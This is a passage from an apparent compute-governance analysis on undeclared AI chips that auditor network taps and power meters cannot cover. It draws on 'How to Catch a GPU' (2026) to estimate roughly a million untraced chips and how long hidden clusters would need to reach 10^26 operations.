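Undeclared chips produce no logs for an auditor to sample, and they have no auditor-installed network taps or power meters. The tap design by Cankaya and colleagues does not cover undeclared hardware, which Cankaya considers an important problem with solutions that are more political than technical.

Production records give a rough idea of how much hardware could be missing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million is probably traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That is about five times the size of the 200,000-GPU fleet in the earlier calculations, though the chips are not necessarily all in one place.

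*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but that nobody can rule out a hidden one with full confidence. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 100,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. A site a tenth as large would take about 290 days, as long as the unexplained 1% of the declared fleet would take. Finding such sites depends on chip tracking, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.
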